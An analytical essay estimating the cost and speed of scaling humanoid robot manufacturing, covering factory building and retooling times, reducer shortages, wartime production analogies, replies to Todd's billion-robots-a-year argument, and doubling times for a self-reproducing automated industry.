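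Robots that last four years add a replacement cost to the initial purchase, since those from the first year need replacing in the fifth. At 3.2 million robots a year, a buyer would have paid for 15.8 million after five years, at a cost of $791 billion, to keep 12.65 million at work. Maintenance at a quarter of the purchase price each year would add $158 billion a year once the whole workforce was in place. Rapid wear in the earliest robots would matter little, since they would also be the slowest and the buyer would want to replace them anyway.

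The bureau's capital stock excludes land because nobody produces it, but this omission makes little difference. Even a 1,000-acre site at $100,000 an acre would cost $100 million, a small part of the price of a multi-billion-dollar plant. Sites with enough electricity are scarcer, and a buyer may have to pay for power lines and generators that don't appear in any factory's accounts.

Interest is a bigger item. A buyer who borrowed $633 billion at 8 per cent and repaid it over the robots' four-year life would pay about $131 billion in interest. Borrowing $5.7 trillion for plants at the same rate over 20 years would cost nearly $5.9 trillion in interest, doubling the total cost. At 4 per cent, a rate a government might get, the interest on the plants would be $2.7 trillion. A buyer spending its own money would pay no interest, but would give up what the money could have earned elsewhere.

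For a buyer starting from empty land, robots make up only a tenth of the $6.3 trillion, so cheaper or more productive plants would save far more than cheaper robot designs, such as fixed arms and wheeled carts, though these designs are the best argument that the totals are too high. Forethought guesses that AI control of machines and robots could make physical capital grow two to four times as fast. If that speedup came entirely from more output per plant, the plants needed to match US manufacturing would cost $1.4 to 2.8 trillion. The speedup is a guess about AI systems that do not yet run factories, and better management cannot remove the physical limits of a chemical reaction or a furnace.

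### The totals beside present spending

The comparisons below assume that Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta together spend about $740 billion on capital projects in 2026.

Staffing the supply chain that makes 10 million robots a year with robots would cost $85 billion, about six weeks of the four companies' combined spending. Robots for US manufacturing, including replacements for worn-out ones, would cost $158 billion a year for five years, or about a fifth of the companies' annual spending. If robots that could do the work were for sale, money would therefore not be the main obstacle to staffing existing American factories with them. Building new plants as well would take all four companies' spending for eight and a half years.

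There is no good official total for world manufacturing investment. If the world's factories are worth $34 trillion, and manufacturers replace or add a tenth of that each year, they invest about $3.4 trillion a year. At that rough rate, the robots and new plants needed to match US manufacturing would cost as much as the world invests in factories in nearly two years. Robots for world industry would cost $44 trillion, or about 13 years of that investment, and most of the first robots would have worn out by the end of that period.

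Construction could delay new plants even if the money were available. American companies invested $219 billion in factory buildings in 2025, according to FRED's *Private fixed investment*. If a third of the $5.7 trillion manufacturing stock is buildings, replacing them would take almost nine years at that rate. But investment can rise quickly. It was $82 billion in 2021 and nearly tripled by 2024, partly because building costs rose.

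## How fast robot output could grow with human workers

If money is plentiful and people build and run the factories, the world could plausibly be making 5 to 10 million humanoids a year three years after a surge in demand. Todd's figure of a billion a year within five years would require faster growth than wartime arms industries achieved.

Money would be a small obstacle at first. At 12,000 dollars of capital for each robot of yearly capacity, assembly and parts plants for 10 million robots a year would cost about 120 billion dollars, or two months of the combined capital spending of Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta. Time is the harder problem, because someone has to prepare a site, put up a building, wait for the machines, install them, bring the line up to speed and find enough parts.

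### Site and building

Denain and Rivière think a new factory in China could take 6 to 9 months if cost didn't matter, though 10 to 12 months is more usual. In most Western countries it takes two years or more. These times run until the first trial production, not full output.

Their main example is Tesla's car plant in Shanghai, which they say went from groundbreaking to trial production in 8 months. Nine months is closer, since Tesla held the groundbreaking ceremony in January 2019 and reported trial production in its results that October. The example therefore supports the slow end of the Chinese range better than the fast end.

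The Western figure fits Tesla's record. Its car plants in Texas and Berlin took nearly two years or longer from the first site work to the first deliveries. In Berlin, Tesla had hoped to open in July 2021 but waited until March 2022 for its final environmental permit. More money lets a contractor work day and night and order steel before the drawings are finished, but it does little to speed up a permit or a connection to the electricity grid.

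Tesla's new Optimus plant in Texas may start production less than two years after construction began. Construction started at the end of March 2026, and by September builders had put up most of the main steel frame and were pouring concrete on several floors (Zhou, 2026, *Tesla's Optimus Ramps Up*). Electrek's *Tesla pushes Optimus V3 reveal later this year* (2026) reports that Musk expects production to begin around summer 2027, about 15 months after construction started. However, Musk's dates for Optimus have often slipped, and Tesla entirely missed his target of roughly 10,000 robots for 2025.

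### Retooling an existing plant

A buyer can avoid constructing a new factory by taking over a car plant. Denain and Rivière estimate that fully retooling one in the United States would take 6 to 10 months. They see less advantage in doing this in China, where a new plant can be ready just as quickly.

They write that Ford converted its 3-million-square-foot Louisville plant from petrol to electric vehicles in 8 to 10 months. This must be the planned length of the shutdown, because Ford stopped making petrol cars there in December 2025, four months before they published, and had said that its new electric pickup would launch in 2027. The figure is therefore weak evidence of how long a conversion actually takes.

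Fremont is a better test because it has produced robots. Musk planned to remove the old car lines in May 2026 and start making robots in late July or August. Electrek quotes him calling this "an insanely fast speed". On 21 October, five and a half months after the old lines made their last cars, Tesla announced the start of production on the high-volume line. That was later than planned but a little faster than Denain and Rivière's range.

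| Project | Work began | First output | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tesla cars, Shanghai (new plant) | January 2019 | October 2019 | about 9 months |
| Tesla Optimus, Texas (new plant) | March 2026 | summer 2027, planned | about 15 months |
| Tesla Optimus, Fremont (retooling) | May 2026 | October 2026 | 5.5 months |
| Ford electric pickup, Louisville (retooling) | December 2025 | 2027, planned | over 12 months |

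A buyer with enough money can pay a carmaker to give up a plant that is still in use, which saves more than a year in the West. The number of such plants is limited, and people would still want cars.

### Delivery and installation

Machines can take longer to arrive than the building takes to construct. Precision grinders, for example, can take many months. A buyer can reduce the delay by ordering before construction starts or by paying another customer for their place in the queue. But buying a place doesn't increase the number of machines, so if every robot maker wants grinders at once, the grinder makers have to expand first.

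Once the machines arrive, technicians have to level, connect and test them, and then show that they make good parts. Adding crews speeds up this work until they get in each other's way. Ordinary labour is unlikely to be the main problem. Denain and Rivière estimate that a plant the size of Tesla's in Texas takes 2,000 people to build, so the twenty plants needed for 10 million humanoids a year would take 40,000, or about half a per cent of America's 8.2 million construction workers. The factory's own staff can train while others finish the building.

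### The ramp

Musk said in October 2026 that the Fremont line would need "a year, maybe longer" to reach its planned rate (Owens, 2026, *Tesla begins humanoid production in California*). Even if it takes only a year, Tesla will have needed more than 17 months to get from the last cars to full robot output, and converting the line would account for less than a third of that time. Electrek notes that the Cybertruck took over a year to go from first production to meaningful volume, although Tesla had long experience of making cars.

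Musk explained that production would ramp up only as fast as the "slowest, dumbest part in the entire 10,000". If each part had a 1-in-1,000 chance of arriving late or faulty enough to stop the line, Tesla should expect about ten such parts. The chance of having none would be well under 1 per cent.

Spending more money can shorten this delay. If Tesla paid two suppliers to make each part, and their failures were independent, the chance of both failing on a given part would be one in a million, and the chance of any hold-up would fall to about 1 per cent. In practice it would fall less, because a fault in Tesla's design would affect both suppliers.

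A buyer can also make up for a slow ramp-up by building extra capacity. Suppose output climbs steadily over the first year, reaching half of a new plant's capacity after six months. A buyer who needs to be making a million robots a year by then could build capacity for 2 million a year. The extra capacity would cost about $12 billion. Building twice as much would also double the demand for machines, parts and experienced engineers, so this approach works better for one buyer than for a whole industry.

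These delays leave time for only a few rounds of factory building before 2031. A Chinese plant ordered at the end of 2027 could open in September 2028 and reach full output a year later. A plant ordered then for an empty Western site would open around the end of 2029 and reach full output at the end of 2030. The buyer could order every plant on the first day, but would then repeat any design mistake in all of them.

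### Suppliers and reducers

Parts shortages can limit production of even an established product. Tesla (2026) told investors on its July 2026 earnings call that supplies of batteries and electronic components would limit growth in car production. For humanoids, the part in shortest supply is the reducer, and current world output of reducers would support only about 500,000 robots a year.

Without a surge in demand, Denain and Rivière think reducer output will at least double by 2028 and quadruple by 2030, which matches suppliers' existing plans. That would be enough for 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year. With a surge, they think output could rise 10- to 30-fold, enough for 5 to 15 million a year. If all that growth came in the three years after the surge, reducer output would multiply by 2.2 to 3.1 each year.

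Paying for the reducer plants would be fairly easy. Making 10 million humanoids a year, each with 22 reducers, would take about 200 million more reducers a year than the world makes now. At the 60 to 100 dollars per part of annual capacity guessed earlier, the plants would cost 12 to 20 billion dollars. But they would also need about 40,000 grinders, if each grinder could finish 5,000 reducers a year, the rate used earlier for screws.

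The timing of the money matters more here than the amount. A buyer who guaranteed suppliers' orders in 2026 could have reducers ready in 2028, but the same guarantee made in 2028 would save much less time.

### How fast war production grew

Denain and Rivière looked at wars to see how quickly factories can expand under pressure. They compared how much output multiplied each year before and after a sudden rise in demand. The last two columns below follow from their figures.

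| Case | Yearly multiplier before | Yearly multiplier after | Acceleration | Doubling time after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US fighter planes, Second World War | 1.25 | 2.8 | 2.2 | 8 months |
| US tanks, Second World War | 2.57 | 4.47 | 1.7 | 5.5 months |
| Soviet tanks, Second World War | 1.32 | 1.91 | 1.4 | 13 months |
| US synthetic rubber, Second World War | about 1 | 4.65 | 4.7 | 5.4 months |
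| FPV drones, war in Ukraine | 1.11 | 1.32 | 1.2 | 30 months |
| US and EU artillery shells, war in Ukraine | about 1 | 1.7 | 1.7 | 16 months |

A multiplier of 2.8 means that each year's output was 2.8 times the last. To turn it into a doubling time:

doubling time in months = 12 × log 2 ÷ log (yearly multiplier)

American tank output was already multiplying by 2.57 a year before the surge, which makes its growth during the surge less impressive. Synthetic rubber output grew faster than anything else in the table, but even with government funding, the new industry took four years to build up from almost nothing.

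The growth figure for FPV drones, small aircraft that a pilot flies through an on-board camera, is probably too low. Denain and Rivière say production began in artisan workshops and rose to more than 2 million a year. At 32 per cent growth a year, production would have had to start at about 870,000 a year to reach 2 million in three years, which is far too many for workshops. The multiplier may describe a wider group of drones. If so, FPV drones are better evidence for fast growth than the table suggests, at least for simple machines that don't need a purpose-built factory.

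### From wartime growth to robots

Denain and Rivière apply the acceleration, not the wartime growth rate itself. They take 1.4 to 2.2 as the range for the most comparable cases and multiply it by each robot's present growth:

new yearly multiplier = present yearly multiplier × acceleration

Output of quadruped robots doubles every 10 months, which multiplies it by 2.3 each year. The surge would raise that multiplier to between 3.2 and 5.1, so output would double every 5 to 7 months, compared with Denain and Rivière's range of 5 to 8. Output of robotic arms now doubles about every eight years. The same calculation gives arms a doubling time of 10 to 20 months, while Denain and Rivière give 10 to 16 months for arms, drones and wheeled robots together.

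The projection for humanoids assumes that present trends continue until demand surges at the end of 2027. By then, growth has slowed from doubling every 6 months to doubling every 9, and output has reached about 200,000 robots a year. Three years of faster growth then raise output to between 10 and 30 million a year by the end of 2030.

The method gives high estimates for an industry that is already growing fast. Doubling every 9 months multiplies output by 2.5 a year, and an acceleration of 2.2 raises that to 5.5, more than any industry in the table achieved. A more cautious approach is to apply the wartime growth rates directly to humanoids, again starting from 200,000 a year.

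| Growth rate borrowed from | Humanoids a year at the end of 2030 |
|---|---|
| Artillery shells | 1.0 million |
| Soviet tanks | 1.4 million |
| US fighter planes | 4.4 million |
| US tanks | 18 million |
| US synthetic rubber | 20 million |

This gives a range of 1 to 20 million, with fighter planes, probably the most complicated product in the table, near the middle. A commercial surge could be slower than these cases because no government would be ordering carmakers to take part, or faster because a robot able to do most manual work would be worth more to its makers than any weapon. Denain and Rivière don't know which effect would be stronger.

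### Epoch's scenario for 2030

Denain and Rivière also allow for building time and reducers in their final estimates, which are therefore lower than those from their wartime comparison. They expect factory builders to spend much of 2028 preparing capacity, which leaves about two years of fast growth.

| Humanoids a year by the end of 2030 | Denain and Rivière's judgement | Growth from 200,000 |
|---|---|---|
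| 1.5 to 3 million | clearly achievable | 7.5- to 15-fold |
| 5 to 10 million | plausible | 25- to 50-fold |
| above 15 million | only if things go unusually well | over 75-fold |

Output of 5 to 10 million robots would require suppliers to expand reducer production aggressively and several rounds of factories to open on schedule. Output above 15 million would probably also require simple hands, since each dexterous hand adds many small reducers.

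The middle range depends heavily on how much output grows in 2028. Growing 50-fold in three years, to 10 million, means multiplying output by 3.7 a year, which is slower than American tank production grew. If output barely grew in 2028, it would have to multiply by 7 in each of the next two years, and none of the wartime industries came close to that. Reaching the lower end, 5 million, would still mean multiplying output by 5 in each of those years. So 10 million seems possible only if retooled plants and extra shifts raise output during 2028, before most of the new factories open.

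Factories could produce simpler robots in large numbers sooner than humanoids. Denain and Rivière's central estimate for quadrupeds is 8 to 15 million a year by the end of 2030, because quadrupeds need fewer small reducers than humanoids and manufacturers already make many more of them than humanoids. For drones, 100 to 200 million a year looks achievable. Buyers who could redesign their work around wheeled robots, fixed arms and drones would therefore have less reason to wait for humanoids.

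### Todd's argument for a billion a year

Todd reaches a figure about a hundred times higher. The argument has five premises.

1. Robots become good enough to take over many physical jobs.
2. They eventually cost under a dollar an hour to run, so buyers want about a billion a year.
3. Car companies can switch to making robots, as they switched to planes and tanks in the Second World War.
4. Judged by mass, the world's car factories have enough capacity for about a billion robots a year.
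5. The switch takes perhaps less than five years.

Denain and Rivière largely accept the first two conditions for their own scenario, in which robots can also do most manual tasks and face "nearly unlimited demand". Todd's running cost looks reasonable if the robot becomes as cheap as he expects, since his assumptions come to about 80 cents an hour for a $10,000 machine, excluding the cost of running its AI.

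The wartime comparison is weaker than it sounds, because carmakers also built new plants. Ford built its most famous aircraft factory, Willow Run in Michigan, from scratch. Construction began in spring 1941, the first complete bombers came out in autumn 1942, and output peaked at about one an hour in 1944. Ford took about three years, with the government paying, to get one product to full output at one site.

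Todd started from 10,000 robots a year. To reach a billion a year in five years, output would have to grow tenfold every year. If output grew as fast as American synthetic rubber production, the fastest of the wartime cases, it would take seven and a half years. At the growth rate of fighter plane production, it would take more than eleven. Todd's own slower case, which doesn't involve car plants and has output doubling every year, takes 17 years.

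Workers could also run short at this scale. Denain and Rivière's staffing range, based on battery and car plants, implies that building a billion robots a year would take 4 to 12 million assembly workers. With five supplier jobs for each assembly job, the total would be roughly 24 to 72 million, or about 5 to 15 per cent of today's manufacturing workers. Many could come from the car industry, but companies might still have to recruit and train tens of millions of people in five years.

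### Replies to Todd

In the discussion of the post, the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo offered what he called wild guesses. For a world without superintelligent AI, he imagined a repeat of the Second World War in which humanoid robots were the key to victory. He had the impression that combat aircraft production rose about tenfold in one or two years early on and then roughly doubled each year. From this he suggested that robot output might grow tenfold a year, from 10,000 to a billion in five years.

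His description of the aircraft industry gives a much smaller total than that. If robot output grew tenfold in each of the first two years and doubled in each of the next three, it would rise from 10,000 to 8 million a year. That is inside Denain and Rivière's plausible range and less than 1 per cent of a billion. Todd noticed part of the problem and replied that five years of tenfold growth sounded like a lot and that wartime industry hadn't quite managed it.

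Kokotajlo guessed that output could reach a billion robots a year within about a year if superintelligent AI directed everything and governments waived the rules. He imagined an AI studying decades of manufacturing data for a week, then producing a plan to refit existing factories to make a million robots a year. The refit would take six months. Todd, who had suggested a speed-up of 2 to 10 times in the post, thought a further fivefold speed-up plausible. These guesses are more about better management than extra spending, and someone would still have to supply the machines.

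Other readers questioned whether a kilogram of robot is as easy to make as a kilogram of car. One pointed out that a humanoid has more motors and joints than a whole car. Todd agreed that allowing a factor of two for this was reasonable, but thought lighter parts might make the work easier. Another commenter disagreed with the objection, arguing that cars and robots share batteries, electronics, motors and sensors, and that robots don't need the giant presses used for car bodies. The point about presses is useful evidence about what the factory floor needs, but not much evidence about the supply of reducers, the gearboxes used in robot joints.

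Building a billion robots a year with 2-kilowatt-hour batteries would take 2 billion kilowatt-hours of batteries, about as much as factories now make annually. Battery output would have to double, which is hard but far easier than multiplying reducer output by 1,300. Todd also relayed a suggestion that this many robots would need ten times the world's lithium output, which seems much too high.

Repairs could be a bigger problem while people still do them. One reader described planes full of technicians flying to the Mexican industrial city of Monterrey to service automated plants. If one technician could look after 100 robots, making a billion robots a year would require another 10 million technicians each year.

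In the most pessimistic reply to the original version of Todd's post, a reader estimated that the scale-up would take 20 years. The reader argued that factories are rarely the bottleneck, because they depend on whole regions of suppliers to keep materials flowing. The reader also compared humanoids to surgical robots and chip-making equipment, which people largely build by hand. That comparison looks dated now that UBTECH says it finishes a robot every ten minutes. The argument about suppliers has held up better, since Tesla had nearly complete robots waiting for hands in 2026.

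Lee's estimate of 10 to 20 years to reach 100 million or a billion robots is close to this. In Cotra and Lee's debate, the comparison is with Waymo, which has working driverless taxis but still needs years to build its fleet and win regulators' approval. This comparison is most relevant to robots in public places, because a factory owner needs fewer permissions to use robots on a private site.

### Where Todd and Epoch disagree

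Todd disagrees with Denain and Rivière about whether car capacity can be converted to robot capacity by mass. Todd treats a car factory as general industrial capacity that can switch to another product. Denain and Rivière count reducers and other parts separately and find that most of the necessary parts capacity does not exist. They largely agree on how long it takes to refit an assembly plant, and all three think demand could be enormous.

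Their different deadlines explain only part of the gap. Suppose output reached 10 million robots a year, the top of Denain and Rivière's plausible range, at the end of 2030 and then grew for two more years. It would reach 78 million a year if it grew as fast as fighter plane production did, and 200 million if it grew as fast as American tank production did, both far short of a billion.

Todd's best answer would be that carmakers already cut many gears. An automatic gearbox usually contains several planetary gear sets. If 40 million cars a year have three sets each, which is a rough guess, carmakers and their suppliers make 120 million sets a year, 40 times the present output of precision planetary reducers. Converting all that machinery could supply 20 million robots a year with six reducers each. However, robot joints need tighter tolerances, and some need other types of gear.

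So car plants could plausibly help robot makers exceed Denain and Rivière's upper figure, but making a billion robots a year would require about another fiftyfold increase in gear sets. Designers might avoid the shortage by using motors that need little or no gearing. Otherwise, a car's mass is a poor guide to how many robots its maker could produce.

### What output in 2026 suggests

Humanoid output is growing about as fast as Denain and Rivière expected, although nobody has a reliable total. *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) gives three counts for the first half of 2026: 19,100 worldwide from Smart Analytics Global, more than 22,000 worldwide from Counterpoint Research, and over 30,000 for Chinese makers alone from a Chinese alliance. The market research firm IDC counted nearly 25,000 worldwide (Koetsier, 2026, *Humanoid Robot Shipments Jump 432%, China Has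 95% Market Share*). An industry report gives the highest figure, more than 40,000 from China (Tao and Zhang, 2026, *China's H1 humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 units*).

Denain and Rivière's trend has output of 16,000 robots in 2025 and a doubling every six months, which implies about 22,000 in the first half of 2026. Counterpoint counted almost exactly that many, and IDC counted slightly more. From there, world output needs to double only about every ten months to reach the 200,000 a year that Denain and Rivière assume for the end of 2027. Tesla alone would make about five times that many if it met its target of 20,000 robots a week by then, but its record gives little reason to expect that.

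In mid-2026, Morgan Stanley raised its forecast for China's humanoid robot shipments that year from 28,000 to 50,000 (Liao, 2026, *China humanoid robot commercialization accelerates, shipments to reach 50,000 in 2026*). By IDC's count, China had shipped nearly half of the new total by the end of June, so even the new forecast implies little growth in the second half.

Robot output has grown more slowly than the tenfold a year that Todd's five-year path requires. Counterpoint's count rose about fourfold from a year earlier, and IDC's rose about fivefold. But these figures aren't a fair test of Todd's argument, which applies only once robots can do human jobs and carmakers start converting their plants. So far, only Tesla has replaced car lines with robot lines on a large scale.

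The 2026 figures are also an uncertain guide to growth after a surge in demand. Yu (2026), in *Humanoid robot shipments top 22,000 in 1H26 as industrial use gains ground*, finds that more robots are going into industry, but many of the robots counted are small models for research, entertainment or data collection. Quadrupling output of these from a few thousand is easier than quadrupling output of full-size factory robots from a million, when every new plant needs its own share of reducers.

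## How fast it could grow if robots build robot factories

If robots can build and run factories, the first plants can make the robots and machines for the next ones. The buyer then pays only for the first plants. Expanding the robot workforce after that takes time and means giving up the revenue the output would have earned. With today's production methods, a fully automated industry that reinvested all its output would probably double in size every one to two years. It would grow more slowly if people consumed much of what it made.

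### The size of the first investment

With reinvestment, the total bill matters less than the size of the first fleet and the doubling time:

robots in use = first fleet × 2^(years ÷ doubling time)

A first fleet of 100,000 robots would cost $5 billion at $50,000 each. Adding about $400,000 of plant per robot brings the total to $45 billion, less than 1 per cent of the $6.3 trillion needed to match US manufacturing. The table shows how that fleet would grow. At one robot per worker, US manufacturing would need 12.65 million robots and world industry about 870 million.

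| Doubling time | Robots after 5 years | Robots after 10 years | Years to staff US manufacturing | Years to staff world industry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 102 million | 105 billion | 3.5 | 6.5 |
| 1 year | 3.2 million | 102 million | 7 | 13 |
| 2 years | 570,000 | 3.2 million | 14 | 26 |
| 5 years | 200,000 | 400,000 | 35 | 65 |

A total of 105 billion robots would be more than ten for every person on Earth, so some shortage would have slowed growth long before then.

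Starting with ten times as many robots saves 3.3 doublings, so a large first investment saves the most time when robots multiply slowly. It saves less than two years if the number of robots doubles every six months, but almost 17 years if it doubles every five years.

Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, makes a similar calculation for the whole US economy in the second part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026). In his model, investors put a fixed share of national output each year into an automated sector, which reinvests everything it makes. If they put in 13 per cent, about what Americans now spend on buildings, equipment and housing, total output doubles in about five years. If they put in 0.1 per cent, it doubles in about twelve years. That smaller share is roughly $30 billion a year, not much more than Tesla plans to spend in 2026.

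A buyer who can trade could begin with a few robot factories, sell some of the robots and buy chips and steel with the money. Without trade, the buyer would have to start bigger, because a closed supply chain also needs mines, steelworks, power stations and chip plants, and one advanced chip plant can cost $20 billion.

### The first estimate: what factories produce in a year

Forethought estimates the doubling time in two ways. Both assume today's physical technology and plenty of cheap AI to control the machines. The first asks how long it takes manufacturing capital to produce its own value:

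doubling time = value of capital ÷ value added per year

US manufacturing used $5.4 trillion of capital in 2022 to produce $2.6 trillion of value added, which implies a doubling time of about 2.1 years. The summary table in Forethought's note has this ratio upside down, giving 0.48, which is the yearly growth rate rather than the doubling time.

The figure of 2.1 years assumes that nothing new starts work until a complete copy of the industry is ready. If each new machine starts work at once, growth compounds continuously at 48 per cent a year, and the doubling time falls to 1.4 years:

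doubling time = ln 2 ÷ 0.48 = 1.4 years

Forethought then adjusts its estimated doubling time of about two years. Complex factories often take more than a year to build, which slows growth. Human labour makes up roughly half the cost of producing capital, and an automated industry would have to replace it with robots, but Forethought expects running day and night to more than make up for that. It also thinks AI control of the machines could cut the doubling time by a factor of two to four. These adjustments bring its estimate to about a year or less.

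Including the robots, at $50,000 per worker, adds about $630 billion to the capital. This raises the doubling time only slightly, from 2.1 to 2.3 years, or from 1.4 to 1.6 years with continuous reinvestment.

### The second estimate: how soon a robot pays for itself

The other method starts with a single robot:

doubling time = cost of a robot ÷ value of its yearly work

An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. Forethought's hypothetical robot does the work of six, worth $240,000 a year. If it costs $100,000 to make, it pays for itself in five months. The summary table also inverts this ratio of cost to annual value.

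This result depends heavily on the replacement ratio. The table applies the same wage to the earlier estimates of price, performance and upkeep.

| Case | Cost of a robot | Yearly value of its work, after upkeep | Time to pay for itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low cost, replaces three workers | $20,000 | $116,000 | 2 months |
| Forethought, no upkeep | $100,000 | $240,000 | 5 months |
| Middle, replaces one worker | $50,000 | $27,500 | 22 months |
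| High cost, replaces half a worker | $100,000 | less than zero | never |

In the last case, upkeep costs more than the robot earns. A fleet of such robots would shrink unless someone kept paying for it.

A wage measures what a robot adds to a plant that already exists, so the wage-based method fits the early years, when robots are taking over human jobs in existing factories. Once those jobs run out, each new robot also needs a new place to work, and the first method is the better guide. Forethought also gives the first method more weight.

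### Paying for new plants within one doubling

The $100,000 cost of a robot includes only the usual ten-year charge for the factory that made it. An industry that doubles every two years has to build a whole second set of plants in that time. Forethought therefore multiplies the plant charge by the usual payoff period divided by the doubling time:

increase in plant charge = 10 years ÷ doubling time

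The charge rises fivefold with a doubling time of two years and tenfold with a doubling time of one year. With a doubling time of five months it would rise 24-fold, so the original answer can't be right for an industry that has to build its own plants.

Forethought judges two years to be long enough because it calculates that robots could produce six times as much value in two years as in five months, while the plant charge would rise only fivefold. The correct multiple for value is 4.8 (24 months ÷ 5 months), so two years would be just too short if a robot's entire cost were plant charge. The error hardly matters, because even in that case the break-even point would be 2.04 years.

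In practice the plant charge is only part of the cost, and the break-even point comes sooner:

yearly value of work × doubling time = other costs + plant charge × 10 ÷ doubling time

| Share of a robot's cost that pays for plants | Doubling time |
|---|---|
| 4% (assembly and main parts plants only) | 0.6 years |
| 31% (every stage back to raw materials) | 1.3 years |
| 100% (extreme case) | 2.0 years |

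The first two shares come from the earlier breakdown of a $50,000 robot. Forethought settles on one to two years, then cuts this to about a year or less because it guesses that human thinking now makes up half of a robot's cost and that AI would do this work almost for free.

The correction is somewhat too large, because a plant keeps working after the industry has doubled. In the fourth part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder makes the same correction for the energy used to build machines, but spreads that energy over the average age of capital in a growing economy, which is 1.44 times the doubling time. On this basis, the plant charge would rise 3.5-fold for a doubling time of two years and about sevenfold for one year.

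### A later estimate from input-output tables

In the first part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder replaces the single ratio for manufacturing with US data on 398 industries. The calculation finds the fastest rate at which all the industries that growth needs can expand together:

output = materials used up + replacement of worn-out capital + growth rate × capital needed

Binder then adds costs one at a time. The figures below assume that all plants run day and night, with normal stops for maintenance.

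| What the model includes | Growth rate per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Free labour, all output reinvested | 0.85 | 10 months |
| Cost of robots and computers | 0.79 | 11 months |
| Costlier mining and replacements for fossil fuels | 0.70 | 12 months |
| Delays in building and delivery | 0.59 | 14 months |
| Some output goes to consumers | 0.32 | 26 months |

Binder's results support Forethought's estimate of about a year, and they don't rely on a large gain from AI management. One likely reason is that Binder's economy concentrates on machinery, metals and construction, while Forethought's ratio covers all manufacturing, including the capital-heavy drug industry.

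The cost of robots makes little difference to the doubling time because most of the capital is in plants, as it was in the estimate for US manufacturing. Binder assumes $30,000 per robot. If robots and computing both cost ten times as much, the doubling time in the second row rises from 11 to 18 months.

These rates apply to an economy that already has the fastest-growing mix of industries, which today's economy does not. Machinery is 1.1 per cent of US output but would be 17 per cent in that mix. According to *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026), electricity generation would take about four years to double and another two to double again. Reusing existing buildings and machines would save at most a few months, because most are in use or, like houses, would do little to help make more factories.

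### If robots cannot do every task

Both of Forethought's estimates assume that robots can do every job in the chain. The economists Jones and Tonetti model output as a combination of tasks that depend on each other, so the tasks that machines do badly hold back the rest. World Commerce Review's *Supercharging AI into explosive growth* says such bottlenecks matter and could make growth trail off. It also finds that automating new tasks fast enough could offset them, though explosive growth might take decades to show.

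Binder replies that if people still had to do one task in 20, production could grow 20-fold before it ran short of workers, because everyone could move to the remaining tasks. That is a good answer for a country with a large workforce, if people can learn the new jobs. But if a buyer has no human workers, a single necessary task that robots can't do stops the whole loop. People still fit wiring harnesses in the most automated car plants, so in 2026 the premise that robots can do every necessary task is the furthest from being true.

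### If prices change

A ratio of dollar amounts gives a doubling time only if prices stay the same. If robots became common, their work would be worth less than $40,000 a year per worker replaced, so the doubling time in the second estimate would be longer. Prices of machine tools and construction would probably rise at first, since every investor would want them at once. Binder expects physical goods in general to become more expensive in the short run.

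One reader of Forethought's note argued that land and capital would become the scarce inputs and that soaring interest rates would make new mines hard to finance. Tom Davidson, who wrote the note with Rose Hadshar, agreed that interest rates would raise costs, but replied that owners would build cheaper, shorter-lived equipment and would have huge revenues to pay for it.

The economist Trammell argues that once general-purpose robots can copy themselves, prosperity could explode without an explosion in GDP, or the reverse. To avoid part of this problem, Binder measures physical output rather than GDP. The input-output tables are still in 2017 dollars, but they are detailed enough to track physical quantities, such as tonnes of steel and kilowatt-hours, fairly closely.

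### Wear, materials and energy

Forethought's first ratio leaves out depreciation. If a tenth of the capital wears out each year, growth under continuous reinvestment falls from 48 to 38 per cent a year, and the doubling time rises from 1.4 to 1.8 years. Including the robots raises the doubling time to about 2.1 years. The simple answer of two years is therefore about right for ordinary factories, because its two main simplifications roughly cancel out.

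The supply of materials is more disputed. A reader objected that a new mine takes over a decade to go from exploration to a feasible project, then about two years of planning and permits and nearly three of construction. Davidson replied that the industry could still double every year if mines take three years to build, by opening eight times as many mines in each three-year cycle as in the one before. That works only if the industry knows where the ore is and starts building well before it needs the metal.

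Binder tests the effect of poorer deposits by raising the capital needed for all mining, including oil and gas.

| Capital needed for mining | Doubling time |
|---|---|
| As today | 11 months |
| Twice as much | 12 months |
| Five times as much | 17 months |
| Ten times as much | 26 months |

Most of this slowdown comes from oil and gas. Binder expects copper, nickel, lead and zinc to need only two to three times as much mining capital over the first several doublings, but building enough capital for an economy four times as large would use up most oil reserves. The doubling time would be about 18 months with solar power and batteries at the costs expected for 2030, and about 17 months with nuclear power.

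Another reader pointed out that a solar panel takes one to four years to generate as much energy as was used to make it (its energy payback time), and argued that a solar-powered factory could not copy itself any faster. Payback time does limit growth with current panels, but the minimum doubling time is shorter because the first panels can help make new ones before their own payback time is up. With continuous reinvestment, a payback time of one year allows a doubling time of about eight months, and four years allows 2.8 years.

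### Construction delays

Factories produce nothing while they are under construction, and the faster an industry grows, the more it loses by waiting. The third part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* uses a simple equation for this:

growth rate = growth rate without delay × e^(−growth rate × delay)

The delay is the average time between spending money on a plant and using it. Binder takes it to be about half the construction time, because builders buy materials throughout the project. A one-year build is therefore a delay of six months. Applied to Forethought's two results, the equation gives these doubling times:

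| Average delay | From 1.4 years | From 5 months |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.4 years | 5 months |
| 6 months | 1.8 years | 8 months |
| 1 year | 2.0 years | 11 months |

Long construction projects more than double the shorter doubling time but add only about 40 per cent to the longer one. Forethought thinks a doubling time of five months would require building factories in weeks, 50 times faster than now. The equation suggests that building times matter less than this. Owners can order plants long before they need them, so ordinary building times would slow growth without stopping it.

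### How much AI management could add

Forethought's factor of two to four for better control of the machines is the weakest part of its first estimate. It comes from two comparisons. The best workers in a firm produce perhaps twice as much as the average worker, and the best firms produce about three times as much as the average firm. Multiplying the two ratios gives six, which Forethought considers too high because building factories quickly is difficult.

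Binder's figures are much lower. A plant at the 90th percentile produces about 50 per cent more than the average plant from the same inputs, and only about a third of the spread between plants comes from things AI could improve, such as management and software. If AI raised output by a third of that 50 per cent, or about a sixth, Forethought's 2.1 years would fall to 1.8. If AI multiplied output by two to four, it would fall to between six months and a year.

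Readers of the note disagreed about whether it understates or overstates the gain. One thought the best workers could be many times better than average, which would make the gain larger. Another noted that metal and chemical plants already run day and night, so better instructions to their workers would not raise output much. The second point seems more important here because metals are among the things a growing industry needs most.

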